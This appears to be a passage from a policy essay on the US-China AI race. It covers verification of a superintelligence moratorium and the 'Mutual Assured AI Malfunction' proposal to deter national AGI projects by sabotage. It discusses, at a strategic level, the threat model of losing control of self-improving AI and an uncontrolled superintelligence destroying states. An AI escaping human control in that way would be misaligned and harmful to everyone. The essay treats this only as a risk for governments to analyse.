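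Futerman draws on Nathan Sears, a political scientist who studied how great powers responded to ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons and damage to the ozone layer. Sears found that efforts to deal with such threats tended to fail when governments put national survival first. Futerman also doubts that a government could race for national survival and then slow down for safety. The original Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort failed. He may overrate the influence of one essay, since Chinese officials can see American spending on AI for themselves, but he identifies a harm of exaggerating the threat.

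In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's focus on long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race to ASI. They add that AI development does not yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips.

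American technology companies have a commercial interest in the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they promote it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, named Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his view. The story could also be true even if companies have a commercial motive for promoting it.

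Some signs suggest that China might not hold back. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited the roadmap as evidence that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The roadmap is good evidence of Alibaba's ambition, but not of a crash program by the Chinese government.

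Reporting from 2026 mostly supports this distinction between companies and the state. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese officials are focused on spreading AI through the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers competing along "other axes of progress", partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of government policy. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

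Late in the year, Chinese ambitions for AI and concerns about its dangers both became more explicit. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article did not call for a slowdown and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The post also reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Days after the article appeared, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of their meeting adds little detail.

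There is fairly good evidence that Beijing has not publicly committed itself to a race for ASI. That evidence is less reassuring about the future, because it would not reveal a secret program, and a company trying to automate AI research could build dangerous systems without any government decision to race.

### What each side could check

Verification is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement. In a trust dilemma, imperfect verification is enough if it keeps each side confident enough in the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman expect states to comply in large part because a race would be dangerous, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard a moratorium as unenforceable.

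Inspections can also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute the rarity of arms control mainly to a tradeoff between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough for a state to trust its rival, but if they see too much, the inspected state may be less safe than it would be in an arms race. For instance, an inspector checking that a base lacks one kind of weapon may find out which weapons it does have.

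The tradeoff is easier to manage when a military technology looks different from its civilian counterpart and is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think an ASI project would meet both. It would need exceptionally large data centres, and states could keep the computers that train such a system separate from those their armed forces use.

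It is doubtful that two rivals could both hold back if ASI grows out of ordinary commercial AI. Each generation of models may be useful to businesses and armies while also helping to build the next. Inspectors would then have to decide when a profitable product had become part of a forbidden project, and a state that agreed to stop would give up near-term commercial and military benefits as well as a distant military goal.

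Buildings, power supplies and chips are the easiest things to check. Katzke and Futerman point out that states can already look for large data centres with their own intelligence tools, such as satellites, so monitoring these sites reveals little that a rival could not find out anyway. They acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. A determined state might also hide computers in a factory that already uses a lot of electricity.

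*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty based on controlling chips, because they are expensive, specialised and made by few suppliers. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, somewhat less than was used to train some leading models of 2025, and would require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would also ban clusters equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues admit that this access could expose sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

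Better algorithms are much harder to detect, because they require no construction and let developers get more from the same chips. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time a treaty took effect, a model trained at their limit of 10^24 operations would be more capable, perhaps much more so, than one trained at that scale in 2025.

A limit on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build ASI on widely available hardware. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. These checks might expose a large program, but they depend on people being willing to talk and are more intrusive than counting chips.

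Knowing more about a rival can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids disaster.

The paper's formulas give the risk of disaster when two teams each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster and their capabilities can vary by twice as much as their safety levels. The risk is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, about 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. Knowing both adds risk because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. But when the teams are less hostile and capability matters little,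 it can be safer for both teams to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own.

The finding applies to teams that are already racing, so it is not an argument against checking that both sides have stopped, but it does affect what inspectors should look at. Counting chips can show whether a state is obeying a limit without revealing its best methods. Inspecting research could catch algorithmic progress that chip counts miss, but it would also show each state how close its rival was to ASI, and that knowledge would be dangerous if the agreement later collapsed.

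## Deterrence by sabotage as an alternative

If rivals are likely to attack a national AGI project, the threat of attack might also discourage anyone from starting one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build on this idea in their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and when the paper was published Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

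*Superintelligence Strategy* objects to a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals could find it, damage it and understand its purpose. Its data centres would be too large to hide, and a government that had called for a race to ASI would struggle to deny that it wanted dominance. The paper argues that the plan assumes other states will accept permanent inferiority, or a risk of human extinction, rather than act to prevent either.

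A diagram in the paper shows what could follow if the United States went ahead with the project. The outcomes depend on whether China sabotages it, whether the United States stays ahead, whether the builders keep control once AI systems are improving themselves, and whether they obtain superintelligence or a decisive weapon. Sabotage leads towards open conflict. If nobody stops the project and its builders lose control, everyone could die. In one example, the project escapes sabotage, stays ahead and remains under control, but never produces superintelligence. The balance of power barely changes, but China still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The authors consider extreme escalation the typical result.

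The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, finds the diagram too pessimistic. He argues that China would have to take superintelligence seriously enough to risk war before anyone had built it, and that even a successful strike might not lead to a wider conflict. He still thinks such a race is unwise.

### How the deterrence would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states use espionage to watch their rivals' AI projects. A state that finds a project capable of producing ASI has reason to sabotage it, or threaten to, whether or not the rival can control the result. The rival could use a controlled ASI to subjugate the state, and an uncontrolled ASI could destroy it. A government that expects this response has less reason to start such a project.

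The responses form an escalation ladder that runs from espionage and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that MAIM will become "the default regime" as governments recognise the danger. It also recommends MAIM, but argues that governments should make it more stable, because states that sabotage each other without agreed limits could easily start a war.

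A state might try to escape MAIM by moving its data centres underground. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, leaving less money for chips. Cooling the machines and later replacing their chips would be difficult. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise the site, and rivals would have years to sabotage it before it opened.

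To keep deterrence stable, governments would tell one another which projects they consider threatening and how they might respond. They would avoid fortifying data centres and would build them far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections, eventually aided by AI, would let a rival tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves consumers. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that a government that wanted MAIM to work might forgo the strongest protection against hackers so that rivals could see what it was doing. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants a guarded site that no spy can enter.

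*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and hostile states, much as governments control the materials for nuclear weapons. Competitiveness covers domestic chip production, military drones and the immigration of AI scientists. The paper rejects a hands-off policy because it would do nothing to stop terrorists from using powerful AI or developers from losing control of it, and a voluntary moratorium because states could not reliably check that others were complying. MAIM has a similar difficulty, since a state has to know what its rival is doing before it can decide to sabotage the rival's project.

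### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that MAIM lacks most of what made MAD effective. Under MAD, both sides know that a missile launch is unmistakable and that retaliation is nearly certain to succeed, but neither is true of sabotage against an AI project.

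Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these are the wrong standards for MAIM, because it works by preemption. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The saboteur does not need weapons that survive an attack, and the threat of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
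| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project that seems likely to produce ASI |
| Response | Retaliation | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to strike back | Rivals' ability to damage the project |
| Likely effect | Near-certain devastation | A delay of uncertain length, or destruction |

This answers the charge that MAIM is a poor copy of MAD, but it also means that MAD's success is little evidence that MAIM would work. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

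### Red lines and late detection

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft treaty on chips, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing a red line. Its rival must be able to see the crossing, and both must know where the line is. The rival must be able and willing to carry out its threat, and the threatened harm must outweigh the gain. The first state must also take both into account when it decides whether to act.

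Abecassis considers the red lines the main weakness. Hendrycks has suggested drawing one at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement, which he and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion". But AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A company that only wants a better programming model may also produce one that is better at AI research. Once the research is fully automated, there may be little time to respond.

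Other possible lines are vaguer. When an interviewer for Lawfare suggested that superhuman ability in hacking or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks answered, "it would depend".

Intelligence services could also misjudge a rival's progress. Jason Ross Arnold warns in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a state watching chips and data centres could miss better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with R1, a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Washington might overlook a similar advance, which could let China win a race to ASI. It might also see chips meant for a national cloud service as the start of such a race, and that mistake could start a war.

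Hendrycks and his co-authors say the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to make the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail, and governments would have reason to resist it.

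Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and ASI, which would give rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. If talks failed to clarify the limits, minor sabotage could serve as a warning.

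The comparison with cyberattacks is imperfect because a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, but may not know which stage of automating research its rival will consider intolerable. Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily. This would prevent or delay some benefits of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could eventually support earlier red lines, so the disagreement is partly about how much useful AI to give up for a wider safety margin.

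### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Even a state that detected a project in time might only slow it down. Developers monitor training closely and can return to a saved copy if someone corrupts a model. Abecassis notes in his essay for MIRI that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. He had not seen sabotage halt development in any of them, though he acknowledges the sample is small. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that human sabotage may become harder as AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors, and he doubts that a delay of a few months would achieve much.

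Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state has little reason to stop voluntarily, since it loses its program whether it gives up or suffers an attack. A simple calculation shows how effective sabotage would have to be. Suppose a project costs K, would be worth V if it succeeded, and has a probability s of being stopped by sabotage. Leaving other risks aside, going ahead is worth (1 − s)V − K and staying out is worth zero. The threat deters only if

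s > 1 − K/V.

If a successful AGI project is worth ten times its cost, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time to deter it. If sabotage works only half the time, the rival must also threaten harm worth more than four times the project's cost. Abecassis expects this to push states towards such punishment, which could mean attacking targets unrelated to AI and would be much more likely than sabotage to start a war.

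Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money on protection and might choose slower methods less likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Delay can also make the project less valuable, because a lead is decisive only if rivals are far behind, and they could use a few months to catch up. One defender of the proposal, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that stealing a model's weights is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap.

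Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could limit the effect of sabotage by distributing the work across many sites from the start or, after an attack, by moving training elsewhere or rebuilding what it had lost. According to Mazarr, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading developers currently depend on huge data centres, have poor security and rely on fragile chip supply chains. They argue that a state trying to fix all these weaknesses would spend so much time and effort that it would fall behind.

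Their reply is fairly convincing for the near term, but a state can plan for a time when training needs fewer machines or can be spread across many small sites. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that governments could agree to keep their computers concentrated and exposed. But deterrence is supposed to be necessary because governments don't trust each other, and such an agreement would require much of that missing trust.

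### Whether a nuclear power would risk it

A government that can sabotage a project may still be afraid to do so. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could encourage that choice by threatening massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. For deterrence by sabotage to work, governments would also have to stop regarding AI training as normal business and the bombing of data centres as an act of war.

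Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for total dominance. They regard the bid as the aggression and the sabotage as self-defence, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They add that intelligence services already spy on rivals' technology and that cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on it. This makes the lower rungs of the escalation ladder believable, but it gives less support to the upper rungs, which a state would need if covert sabotage failed.

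The historical evidence is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that states have seldom attacked to stop a rival's weapons program, even when it made strategic sense, and that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. American action against Iran shows that some states will attack. But Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so its case is weak evidence of whether China would attack the United States.

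In December 2025, Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China will expect an American ASI to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as predicted. They also imply a 17% chance that China causes such a delay and the United States does not back down, which is the path most likely to lead to a major war. These are one researcher's judgments, but they suggest that MAIM could have a moderate chance of working and still carry a substantial risk of disaster.

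Delaney thinks Russia has more reason to attack than China does, because Russia cannot compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry might choose preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best systems. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would therefore not be enough to prevent an attack.

### Pressure to strike early

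Waiting for better evidence is dangerous under MAIM, because the first state to build ASI might be able to block any attack. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with growing suspicion. Arnold describes in the AI Frontiers article how this suspicion could reinforce itself, because a state whose rival thinks it is close to ASI may expect an attack and decide to attack first.

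Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to ASI would create these fears with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for communication, inspection and gradual escalation would reduce them. They are right that critics sometimes blame MAIM for the dangers of the race itself. However, under their plan governments would also prepare means of sabotage and leave their own data centres exposed, which would give an advantage in a crisis to whoever strikes first.

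Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, gather better intelligence, and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. They would also disperse and protect their data centres, so that a surprise attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Both proposals contradict the advice to keep data centres vulnerable.

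Mazarr recommends this because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one state absolute dominance. He thinks leaders will probably see this and stay calm, and that neither government yet behaves as if strategic defeat were near. If he is right, MAIM is designed for a crisis that is unlikely to occur. But if a recursion can turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, hardened sites would protect the leading state's project just when its rivals had most reason to stop it.

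### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

The critics of MAIM mostly compare AI projects with nuclear arsenals. Gibbons argues that the comparison needs more scrutiny on command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to order a nuclear first strike, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

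But AI companies release models to the public, which nobody does with nuclear weapons, and people may later use those models to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure. Under MAIM, a threat against Washington or Beijing may discourage a national project, but it does not stop a criminal from misusing a model that a company has already released. The strategy relies on nonproliferation to prevent that. MAIM also assumes that a government can restrain its own developers, but a chief executive might start a recursion before officials have decided whether to allow it.

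Gibbons' point also weakens the Manhattan Project comparison. The wartime government commissioned the bomb and controlled its use, whereas private companies now build the leading AI systems and sell access to them. A secret government site would not remove the dangers of systems already in public use. Gibbons wants the US government to have time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a crash program would make that harder. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) similarly argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

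The historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues more broadly, in *Against historic normalization*, that such comparisons often give false comfort because people already know that the earlier story ended well. The nuclear arms race did not end in nuclear war, so a new form of deterrence named after the old one can sound safer than it is.

### Threats or negotiated trust

*Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Manhattan Trap* agree that rivals would not wait for a national project to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the threat of sabotage to make governments hold back, while Katzke and Futerman rely on a shared preference for restraint, backed by verification.

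The threat of sabotage might turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone scores 4 and mutual restraint scores 3, so the threat would have to cut the score for racing alone below 3. A state that holds back also has less to lose by trusting first if it can protect itself by sabotaging its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly describe deterrence as an "organic pathway toward cooperation", arguing that wary states will not accept limits that nobody can enforce.

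Preparing for sabotage could also destroy the trust needed for an agreement. A government that finds foreign code in its data centres cannot easily tell whether the intruder wants to enforce restraint or to win the race. Katzke and Futerman's approach avoids this provocation, but it depends on both governments keeping an agreement even when cheating looks advantageous. If one cheats, negotiation alone gives the other no way to stop it.
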